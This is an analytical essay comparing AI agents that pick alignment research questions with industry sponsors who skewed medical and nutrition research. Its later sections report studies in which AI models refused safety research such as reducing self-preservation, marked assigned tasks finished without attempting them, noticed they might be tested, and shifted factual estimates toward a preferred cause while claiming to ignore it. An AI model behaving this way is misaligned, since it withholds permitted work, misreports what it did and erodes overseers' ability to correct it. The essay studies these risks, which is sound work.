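# AI-chosen alignment research agendas and the analogy with industry sponsorship

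## Sponsored science and AI agents that choose alignment questions

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and to detect when they do not. Researchers might test whether a chatbot lies when telling the truth would lose it a reward, search a model's internal activity for a goal nobody gave it, or try a training method that should stop a model from flattering users. Staff at AI companies, universities and government institutes do this work, and they now delegate much of it to research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out research steps over many hours. A research agent writes the code, runs the experiments and reads the output, and sometimes it also helps choose what to study.

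Industry funding of science has long raised concerns about who decides what to study. A sponsor funds research and has a stake in what it finds, as when a drug company funds trials of its own drug. Sponsors have at times skewed whole fields without producing any false results, by funding some questions and not others. An AI model may also have a stake in alignment research, at least in principle, because an unfavorable finding can lead a company to restrict, retrain or replace it. This possible stake is the basis for comparing an AI agent that chooses alignment questions with companies that chose research questions in medicine or nutrition.

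A research agenda is the set of questions that researchers study, together with those they considered and left out. The omitted questions are easy to forget because they don't lead to papers. Agenda bias is a skew in the choice of questions to study, and it can exist even if every published result is correct.

### A wrong answer and a missing question

Suppose a company that sells a painkiller runs a trial against a rival drug, gives the rival at too low a dose, and announces that its own product works better. That result is biased because it gives a misleading answer to a fair question. Now suppose the company instead pays for twenty well-run trials of whether the drug relieves pain, and none of whether it harms the liver. All twenty trials give correct answers, but a doctor who reads them will still get the wrong idea of the drug.

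The usual scientific safeguards work on the first problem. A referee can spot the low dose, and another team can repeat the trial with a proper one. But repeating any of the twenty honest trials would only confirm its result. Peer review, replication and statistical rechecking examine one study at a time, so they miss agenda bias, which is a property of the whole set. Nobody can detect it without some idea of what the set should have contained.

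The same distinction applies to AI. A team could produce a biased result by reporting that a model never flatters its users when the test was too easy. Or the team could show correctly and repeatedly that the model doesn't flatter, but never examine whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is unobserved.

### Ten possible failures, eight clean tests

How far can correct studies mislead? A small calculation gives a feel for it. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

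A model has ten possible failures. Each has a 10% chance of being present, independently of the rest, and a test for a failure always gives the right answer. Before any testing, the chance that the model is free of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that something is wrong. A research agent then tests eight of the ten and finds all eight absent. The chance that at least one of the other two is present is

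$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19,$$

or 19%. A reader of the eight papers has good reason to feel better than before. But 19% is the right figure only if the agent's reason for stopping at these eight had nothing to do with where the failures were likely to be. Perhaps it worked through an alphabetical list and ran out of time.

Suppose instead that the agent skipped the two because it expected trouble there, and that each of them has a 40% chance of being present. The figure becomes

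$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64,$$

or 64%. The published record is the same in both cases, down to the last line of the eighth paper.

The 10% and 40% figures are consistent if two of the ten failures have a 40% chance each and the other eight have a 2.5% chance each, since the average is then 10%. An outsider who cannot tell the failures apart is right to start with 10% for each, but wrong to keep that figure for the last two after an agent that could tell them apart has chosen not to study them. With these numbers, the true risk of at least one failure was about 71% before testing, and eight correct studies reduced it to 64%. The outsider believes they reduced it from 65% to 19%.

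A gap in testing can also leave little risk. A careful agent would have tested the two suspicious failures first. If it found no problem with those or with six of the others, the remaining two would carry a 2.5% risk each, or about 5% jointly. The risk from two untested failures out of ten can therefore be 5%, 19% or 64%, depending on why they were left untested. Even testing one of the two may not help much, because a single remaining failure at 40% is worse than two at 10% each. A count of what researchers have covered shows the size of an omission but not the reason for it, which matters just as much.

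The 64% figure depends only on a link between being skipped and being likely to go wrong. That link could come from self-interest, but it could also come from a preference for tidy experiments, so the arithmetic doesn't require a motive.

### Why a gap in alignment research can stay open

Real tests miss things and real failures come in clusters, so the true situation is more complicated than ten independent coins. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, address this case in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments. It starts from the premise that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to study measurable proxies instead, such as scores on honesty tests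 or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much these reveal about alignment.

Neglected questions are easier to notice in research on making models more capable. A team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats the process, and a question the team neglected will often show up as a disappointing score. In alignment, the corresponding signal would be a deployed model taking a harmful action. Bowkis and colleagues grant that whole fields have spent decades on bad ideas and recovered, as physics did with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. But they argue that recovery took repeated cycles of error and correction, and that with a dangerous enough system the first error could be catastrophic.

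They also describe how correct papers can add up to a wrong verdict. Ten papers might each offer evidence that the next AI model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same unexamined assumption about how such models work, they would all fail if that assumption were false, and a reader who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. A single agenda can easily have both this problem and the one in the calculation above, which came from what the eight papers left out.

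Bowkis and colleagues address the choice of questions only in a footnote, where they list "steering a body of research" among the tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Steering includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If they are right, a human supervisor's approval of an agent's proposed agenda is weak evidence that the agenda is sensible.

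### How much research agents choose today

For now, people seem to make the large choices. The most detailed published numbers come from two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each reporting on itself.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The term comes from a scale of 0 to 5 for rating how far AI has automated each task in the field, which *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed. That paper is from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. At level 3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it is given a high-level request and completes most of the task, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Only at level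 5, as Mint relays Anthropic's description, would the system identify the problem and work out for itself what needed doing, and Anthropic places none of its measured work there. The 26% therefore measures who carries out research and does not show that Claude sets a quarter of the agenda.

The 26% figure is also not specific to alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic considers these shares conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so the shares probably understate the effort. Even so,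 the 26% could rise or fall considerably without any change in how Anthropic does alignment research.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Epoch AI describes its own ratings on this scale as "quite subjective", and in Anthropic's case a version of the system under study did the rating, using records that outsiders cannot consult. The rise from under 1% to 26% is steep enough that some of it is surely real, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

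OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, addressed the choice of questions more directly. OpenAI wrote that "People still set our research priorities", and that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, it found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

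This fits the claim that people are in charge, but the planning figure measures volume of text, which is a poor measure of influence. Choosing which experiment to run can take one short sentence, even when the code to run it is long, so an agent could steer the research a fair amount in very few words. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Public benchmarks don't provide the missing evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly test software engineering and hardly cover generating and ranking research questions.

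An agent may also choose most of the research questions within a topic that a person picked, and people won't catch those choices in a priority-setting meeting. An agent told to probe a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and what counts as a hit. Bowkis and colleagues make this observation about work that agents already do. Some trials give agents more choice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one in which Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses about a safety problem that people had picked.

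The newest evidence comes partly from outside the companies. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and most of the speed-up came from their using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". This is better evidence than a company's own account, but its value is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start.

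Five days later Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The threshold concerns speed, so a laboratory could in principle meet it with people choosing every question, though faster work leaves them less time to think about each choice.

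OpenAI is aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could generate research questions with less human supervision, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. OpenAI says such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

### The agent as sponsor

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a possible later stage in which agents propose the research directions, and increasingly the measures of success, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with its grants. The agent would still shape the agenda as a sponsor did, by deciding which questions come up at all, even though it applies for the money rather than providing it. If people choose only from the agent's list, they cannot fund a question it left out.

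The claim to test is that an AI agent choosing alignment questions is like a sponsor because it has a stake in the answers and its choices can bias the field even when each study is sound. The claim has four parts, and some could be true even if others are false.

The first part of the analogy is interest: whether the answers matter to the agent in anything like the way sales matter to a company, or whether the stake belongs to the firm that built it. The second is selection, or whether agents steer away from threatening questions, meaning those whose answers could go against the chooser's interest, for example by leading to a model being restricted or replaced. Selection alone accounts for the gap between 19% and 64% in the invented example, and an agent with no interests could still select badly. The third is scale, or how much of a field one chooser can reach. A sponsor's budget limited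 its reach, while copies of one model can work for many research groups at once. The fourth is records. Sponsors kept the reasons for their choices in internal files, while an agent leaves a log of its messages, tool calls and written reasoning, which may or may not contain the reason it passed over a question.

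## How sponsors tilt a field with sound studies

Companies that sponsored research in medicine and nutrition had a stake in the answers, and their influence is documented at each step. They picked topics, framed the questions, found researchers, decided which projects continued and which results were published, and then promoted the results they liked. A company could cheat at any of these steps, and some did. But every step also left room for choices that no referee would object to, and those choices matter most for the comparison with an AI agent.

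Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) catalogued such tactics in *The Science for Profit Model*. They read 68 works on corporate attempts to influence science and its use in policy, coded them line by line, and sorted the results into 5 broad strategies and 19 narrower ones. The works cover eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, drugs and medical devices, and tobacco. Some of the 19 narrower strategies concern lobbying or attacks on critics, but the ones below affect which studies exist and who hears about them.

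| Step | Tactic | Industries, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Fund research that is "safe" because of its focus | 8 |
| Topic | Shape or undermine the research of outside bodies | 4 |
| Framing | Control the design and analysis of funded studies | 7 |
| Researchers | Recruit and fund people who will carry the message | 8 |
| Continuing | Hide or prevent "risky" research | 4 |
| Publishing | Control reporting and suppress unfavourable results | 8 |
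| Publishing | Fill the literature with favourable studies | 7 |
| Promotion | Spread favourable science through printed materials, events and the press | 8 |

Legg and colleagues looked only for works that investigate corporate influence, so the counts show how widely a tactic has spread across industries, not how often an ordinary company uses it. An industry may also be missing only because nobody has examined it closely. The first row matters most here. It covers "safe" research, whose topics cannot produce an answer that damages the sponsor, and Legg and colleagues accept that such research can be methodologically sound.

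### The stake and the choice of topic

In its 1950 report, the American sugar industry's Sugar Research Foundation said its dental research aimed to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". The same report conceded that there was evidence against sugar, so the foundation did not need anyone to deny the link between sugar and decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) traced the industry's stake in this research through the foundation's annual reports and 319 documents from the papers of a chemist on its scientific advisory board.

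From 1967 to 1970 the foundation helped pay for Project 269, an attempt to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up dental plaque. Both were legitimate scientific goals, and success with either would have let people go on eating as much sugar as before.

When independent scientists began to link smoking with cancer, tobacco companies funded work on other possible causes, including hormones and "nervous tension", as Legg and colleagues recount. A study of hormones and cancer can be excellent science. Five tobacco companies later funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described its work in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. The centre's peer-reviewed projects, which Bero calls "distracting research", examined such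 questions as whether carpets give off harmful gases and whether an office plant improves the air. None of them dealt with second-hand smoke. The centre did fund work on second-hand smoke, but that work appeared in court cases and not in the scientific literature.

A sponsor can also influence research that someone else pays for. In 1966 the US government's National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. One of its scientists was already working on a way to test which foods cause decay. This work threatened the sugar industry because sugary foods were likely to rank as the worst.

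In October 1969 the industry's research body convened its own panel of experts on tooth decay. The panel included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee, which was discussing the programme's priorities that same month. The ninth member, a scientist whose work had identified ordinary sugar as the worst cause of one common kind of cavity, was not on the panel. Late that year the industry sent the institute a report on research priorities.

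Kearns and colleagues compared that report line by line with the institute's first call for research proposals, from 1971. The institute had copied or paraphrased 78% of the industry's text, and the borrowed lines made up 40% of what the call said about priorities. The call left out a standard test for foods that damage teeth, though nobody at the institute's workshop a year earlier had argued against developing one.

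The overlap is weaker evidence of industry influence than it seems. The steering committee had drawn up much the same list in October, before the industry's report arrived. In September, the institute's scientific director for in-house research had told an industry symposium that cutting out sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". The institute may have already agreed with the industry and simply welcomed ready-made text. Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute took this view, and they note that they relied on one set of industry documents and could not interview the people involved.

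The documents do establish that the industry heard about the priorities before the public did, discussed them with the people who were setting them, and supplied some of the wording. This was also cheap, as the foundation put $12,000 into Project 269, while the public programme had a budget of $6 million.

### Framing a question so that the answer is welcome

After choosing a topic, a sponsor still has to decide exactly what to ask. In a drug trial, the choice of comparator (what the drug is tested against) can determine much of the outcome in advance. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most of the industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. These comparisons answer real questions, but they don't tell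 a doctor whether a competitor's existing drug would work just as well.

The sponsor also chooses what to measure. A trial can count heart attacks or use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, which is quicker to measure but may not track what patients care about. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) lists surrogate endpoints among the design choices open to a company, along with doses, the type of patient and the length of the trial. He reports that Merck used most of these techniques across its trials of the drug rofecoxib.

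Sponsors can also influence which possible causes of a problem get studied. According to Bero in the National Academies proceedings, research funded by the gambling industry tends to look at the psychology and genes of people who become addicted. Such research may well find real differences between people, but it won't show how a gambling machine's design affects them unless someone also varies the machine.

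Researchers can measure the combined result of such choices, at least for drugs. The funding effect is the statistical link between who pays for a study and whether its conclusion favours the payer. The usual measure is a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of industry-funded studies that favour the product}}{\text{share of other studies that favour the product}}$$

A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Sismondo reports that it found industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, that would imply about 64 out of 100 for industry-funded trials. The figures for harms were too uncertain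 to show a difference in either direction.

The industry-funded trials did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments or how completely they followed them up. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. So the standard checks did not detect whatever produced the funding effect.

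Choice of comparator could produce an effect of this size without a single bad trial. Take some invented numbers. Suppose new drugs beat a placebo in 90% of trials, and beat an established competitor in 50%. A company uses a placebo in 80% of its trials, and an independent funder uses one in 40%. Everyone runs the trials properly and publishes every result. The company then gets a favourable result in

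$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82,$$

or 82% of its trials, and the independent funder in

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66,$$

or 66%. The risk ratio is 0.82/0.66, about 1.24, which is close to the Cochrane figure. Repeating the company's trials would confirm them.

This shows only that the mechanism is strong enough to produce the ratio, which could have other causes. Companies might not publish their failures. They might also fund a large trial only after early results look good, which would raise their success rate without misleading anyone. Sismondo argues that the gap must be industry bias, because he sees no reason to think independent funding pushes results in a consistent direction. That does not quite follow, since the two groups of funders may be testing drugs with different prospects.

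### Who does the work, and what happens to it

Bertram Cohen of the Royal College of Surgeons of England led Project 269. A 1968 newspaper article, which Kearns and colleagues cite, described him as having "little sympathy for those who would ban sweet things". The sugar and confectionery industries paid for him to have a bigger laboratory with monkeys, but the money need not have given him this opinion. A sponsor only has to find a scientist who sincerely holds a convenient view and give him a bigger laboratory. Philosophers of science call this pattern industrial selection.

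*The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding. In drug research, sponsors often don't need to win over independent scientists. By Sismondo's figures, 70–75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations, companies that run trials for hire.

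A sponsor who pays for research can usually stop it. Philip Morris had a laboratory that studied whether rats become addicted to nicotine. According to Legg and colleagues, when the results began to go against the company's interests, it ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. The company was objecting to his findings rather than to any flaw in his methods.

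Finished studies can also go unpublished. Bero reports in the National Academies proceedings that seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published. She and her colleagues also found published reports that had replaced the planned main outcome with a different one that was statistically significant. That is misreporting, and a careful reader with the original protocol could catch it. But leaving a trial unpublished doesn't alter the published ones, so someone reading those would find nothing wrong with them.

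Promotion then affects how much evidence there seems to be. Legg and colleagues report that one trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so anyone counting papers would have included it six times. To influence opinion about dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes, the chemicals industry's public relations firm organised more than 400 media interviews in five months. Other scientists also cite industry trials more often than independent ones. Sismondo allows that this may simply be because companies have better resources for promotion, including physicians they employ to give talks from prepared slides.

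### How much topics differ by funder

Individual cases show that these things happened, but not how common they are. For *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases for studies of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. They included studies from any field up to September 2017 and left out work that dealt only with methods or results. They found 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, seven analysed internal industry documents of the kind that lawsuits have brought to light, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers.

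The three groups of studies support different conclusions. The 19 comparisons found that industry tends to favour topics connected with things it can sell, which shows that funders differ but not why. The seven document studies provide evidence of motive, since they describe companies promoting topics that would help their legal and policy positions, but they cover only companies whose files became public. In the surveys and interviews, researchers were generally aware that funding could affect priorities. Their opinions about industry's proper role tended to match whether they accepted its money, according to the University of Sydney (2018).

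Cambridge University Press' *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* summarises a study in which researchers searched the websites of ten of the largest food and drink companies for academic research the companies had funded. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to Mars had usable lists. The researchers identified 37 projects, which had produced 204 publications. About 40% of the publications were about physical activity, while Akl and Khamis report that only about 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if each paper is good, together they are a lopsided set for readers who want to know why people gain weight.

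But 33 of the 37 projects belonged to Coca-Cola, so the 40% mostly describes one company. The study also had no comparison group to show what share of independently funded papers deal with exercise, so it is hard to judge how unusual Coca-Cola's share is. And the projects a company lists on its website may not be typical of everything it funds.

The best figures on the size of industry's presence in nutrition research come from Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues (2020), in *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*. They examined all 1,461 research articles that ten leading nutrition journals published in 2018. The food industry had some declared involvement in 196 of them (13.4%), a wide category that includes donated products and money for unrelated research. It had directly funded 120 of the 196. Among the articles with industry involvement,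 55.6% reported findings that favoured the industry's interests, compared with 9.7% in a random sample of the same size from the same journals.

That is nearly a sixfold difference, far larger than the funding effect for drugs. The choice of topic probably explains part of it. Sacks and colleagues matched the two samples by journal but not by subject, and an article about children's sleep, for example, has little chance of favouring a food company whatever its results. A company that mostly funds studies of its own products will have many more papers that could favour it. The gap therefore mixes agenda bias with any bias in the results, and the study cannot separate them.

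### The evidence on the other side

An earlier meta-analysis of nutrition studies found a much smaller difference. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72), according to Akl and Khamis. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) describes the result as suggesting a funding effect without establishing one, which seems right. The estimate is close to the one for drugs, but there are not yet enough comparable nutrition studies to be confident in it.

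The evidence on topics is weaker still. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues classified 213 trials on nutrition and obesity, and Fabbri, Chartres and Bero classified 121 studies that followed groups of people over time, in two papers that are both titled *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*. Neither found a significant difference in topics between funders. The researchers note that few of the studies disclosed food-industry money, which left little to compare. Hidden funding could explain why so few did, but 95% of the 121 studies disclosed their funding sources, so perhaps the industry had paid for very few of them.

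Outside nutrition, some economists and management scholars have concluded that commercial ties have not significantly skewed what universities study. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, object that this literature relies on case studies, surveys and interviews, and that scientists may not notice what shapes their own choices. It also looks only at direct links between companies and universities. If a company influences one leading university, and that university influences ten others, a study of direct links will miss most of the effect. The objections are fair, but as Testoni and colleagues acknowledge, they apply equally to studies that did find a skew.

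A study of 95,415 articles published in the 30 most-cited biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018 found that large drug companies were among the 200 most prominent institutions. Their direct co-authorship links with other institutions in that group rose from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second. About 15% of the most frequent research terms related to cancer, and 1% or less to pathogens. These results show that companies are well connected in a field with narrow interests, but not that they narrowed it, since the analysis did not include who funded the articles. The focus on cancer could also reflect the number of people it kills and the choice of journals, six of which specialise in cancer.

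Specialisation offers an innocent explanation for many differences in topic. Mars knows about cocoa, so it would be odd for it to fund research on exercise. Companies also have equipment and expertise that universities lack, and Akl and Khamis accept that access to these has helped medicine. If every funder specialises in a different area, the field can still cover everything.

This argument works only if someone else funds the questions the company leaves out. It also fits some cases better than others. A soft drink maker has no special expertise in exercise, so specialisation is a poor explanation for Coca-Cola's 40%. It also doesn't explain why a sugar foundation stated in advance which kind of solution to tooth decay it was looking for. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that sponsors choose different questions, and that in some documented cases they did so to protect themselves,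 but how often this distorts a whole field remains unclear.

### When sponsorship worked

Having the same interest for decades helped the sugar industry a great deal in tilting the field. In 1950 the Sugar Research Foundation wanted a way to reduce tooth decay without reducing sugar consumption. Kearns and colleagues found that in 2014 its successor organisation was still recommending measures such as fluoride toothpaste over limits on sugar. Hundreds of small decisions by different people can tilt a field if they all favour the same interest for decades. If the industry's interest had changed from year to year, many of those decisions would have cancelled out.

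Sponsors also needed control over money, including the power to withdraw it, because they lost much of their influence over a question once someone else would pay to study it. In 1977 the dental institute finally began work on a standard test for foods that cause tooth decay, and most of the later research took place elsewhere, largely with money from a foundation of the American Dental Association. Industry still helped shape the result. A 1985 conference with industry input agreed on a test, but only for supporting claims that a food was safe for teeth.

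The power to withdraw money matters only if researchers can't get funding elsewhere. Basil Bibby, who had sat on the steering committee, wrote in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on decay-causing foods, and hundreds of generous ones for other work. Since the institute was the country's main funder of dental research, no American group had enough money to study these foods seriously. Bibby had worked on such tests himself and may have felt the neglect strongly. Still, he describes how a gap in research can sustain itself, because the scientists who would have pushed for work on the neglected question never got to build careers on it.

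Finally, sponsors benefited when readers assumed that a large body of evidence covered a field well. Disclosure rules now let readers discount a paper that a company paid for, but they can't reveal which studies were never run. People can even use a gap in the evidence to argue against taking action. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause tooth decay. Industry lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, but according to Kearns and colleagues, another common explanation was that there was still no standard test for identifying those foods.

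## Whose interest an AI-chosen agenda could serve

Everyone knew what the sugar industry sold, so outsiders could work out which findings it would dislike. It is harder to say whose interest an AI agent's skewed agenda would serve. The agent might have something like an interest of its own, but it also works for people who judge its output and usually belongs to a company that sells AI. Each of these possible interests has a counterpart in sponsored science and predicts different gaps in the agenda.

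### Sponsor, grantee or in-house scientist

If the agent is in the sponsor's position, the agenda could serve the agent's own interest. The questions that threaten this interest are about the agent itself or very similar models, such as whether it has a hidden goal or whether a new training method would remove one of its preferences. The agent could still do excellent work on everything else, including flaws in unrelated models.

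Bowkis and colleagues compare the agent to a grantee that needs a funding body's approval. Such an agent would avoid questions that reviewers find hard to follow, or that might take a year and produce nothing, whether or not the answer would be bad news for an AI model. If reviewers liked alarming results, the agent would look for them.

An agent that chooses a research agenda is like an in-house scientist, and the developer it works for has a profit motive. The agenda can serve that motive even if the agent doesn't share it, because the developer decides what to train the agent for and which projects continue. Philip Morris didn't need its lead nicotine researcher to agree before it closed the laboratory. An agenda that served the developer would leave out questions about faults in products already on sale and risks serious enough to delay a launch, though the developer would welcome research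 on faults in a rival's products.

These readings often lead to the same prediction. For example, an agenda might omit the question of whether a company's best model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. Any of the three readings could explain the omission, because a bad answer could get the model retrained and delay a launch, and reviewers would struggle to check the work. A better test is a question on which the readings differ, such as how to replace an old model with a cheaper one from the same company, since that threatens the old model but helps its developer.

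| Role of the agent | Whose interest | Questions likely to be missing | What should change the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The agent's own | Whether this model has hidden goals; how to retrain or replace it | Another model from the same developer chooses |
| Grantee | The agent's, in winning approval | Slow or messy questions; questions that are hard to review | Reviewers reward something else |
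| In-house scientist | The developer's | Faults in the developer's products; risks that would delay a launch | A model from another developer chooses |

The available experiments measure whether models refuse certain research or whether their answers favour certain outcomes. They do not measure which questions models would put on a research agenda, but they can still show which interests such an agenda could plausibly serve.

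### Values from training

Companies give models values on purpose. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that favours good judgement over strict rules, while OpenAI's equivalent document puts more weight on following instructions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such values influence a model's answers against what the user wants, an effect called value leakage.

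In one task they asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The prompt requested the most accurate figure possible, but it also mentioned a bet. If the estimate came out above a threshold, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In other runs the researchers swapped the two causes. They set the threshold at the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. If $g$ is the share of answers on the good side, the share of runs that the bet must have biased is

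$$\frac{g - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}.$$

This was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning about 90% of their answers fell on the good side. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of answers. The Claude models often revised their estimate repeatedly until it fell on the good side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Alibaba's Qwen models were more likely to write openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

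The task is artificial and a wrong number of giraffe spots harms nobody, but a value that most people would approve of changed an answer that should have been purely factual. A research agent with strong moral values might similarly avoid experiments that alignment research needs but that it finds distasteful, such as deceiving another model or training it to be less willing to report wrongdoing.

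### Refusals in a simulated laboratory

More direct evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 Preview (a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5. Another AI model simulated the human users and the output of the assistant's tools. In every scenario the assistant had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and could do the job badly so that the model would change less, or change in a direction the assistant preferred.

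The researchers varied four things:

- **Research motivation:** the purpose of the work. Some purposes related to safety, such as reducing a model's self-preservation, and others were general, such as making it better at mathematics.
- **Research activity:** the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor for a model's output.
- **Replacement threat:** whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different one.
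- **Autonomy:** whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms.

Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research surprisingly often, including work on reducing self-preservation. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not show this pattern. The purpose of the research had the largest effect on refusals, which were far more common for safety-related purposes than for general ones.

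Making the research about some other model, to remove the threat of replacement, did not change the overall refusal rate. This counts against a simple self-protection explanation, which predicts fewer refusals in that case, but does not rule it out. Souly and colleagues point out that a model could still see the other one as its possible replacement. Changes in individual scenarios could also cancel out in the overall rate.

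The reasons the models gave fit better with values than with self-interest. The models sometimes objected that self-preservation can be legitimate, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thinks this is right. A model with such views about AI systems in general would avoid many of the same questions as a model protecting itself, so its agenda could leave out threatening questions even if it weren't selfish.

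Other refusals are harder to criticise. Sometimes the models declined on the grounds that an AI should not help to train itself, or that product changes needed proper human approval, and they offered recommendations instead. Many supervisors would want this caution, but it could still leave a gap in the agenda if nobody else did the work the agent declined.

The refusal rates are not base rates, because the researchers chose the safety-related purposes after earlier versions of Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 had reacted to them in unusual ways. They also instructed the model running the scenario to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless work sound objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework. The researchers also encountered two refusals in their own work, which they treat as anecdotes. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined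 to format text describing these scenarios.

The finding of no sabotage also has limits. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and Opus 4.5 Preview in 17.1%. The researchers could not read GPT-5's full reasoning.

The runs without a user come closest to an agent choosing its own work. The two models often marked tasks as finished in these runs without attempting them. In some cases they gave in after two or three automatic reminders, having reconsidered whether the work was really harmful. These refusals left a trace because someone had assigned the task. An agent that picks its own questions could leave one off its list without ever having to refuse it.

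UK AISI's follow-up study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four later Claude models and reports near-zero refusals from the two most recent, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The earlier refusals were therefore specific to particular models, and Anthropic may well have trained them away. That makes the newer models more useful assistants, but a model that carries out a task when told to might still never suggest it.

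### Strategic self-protection

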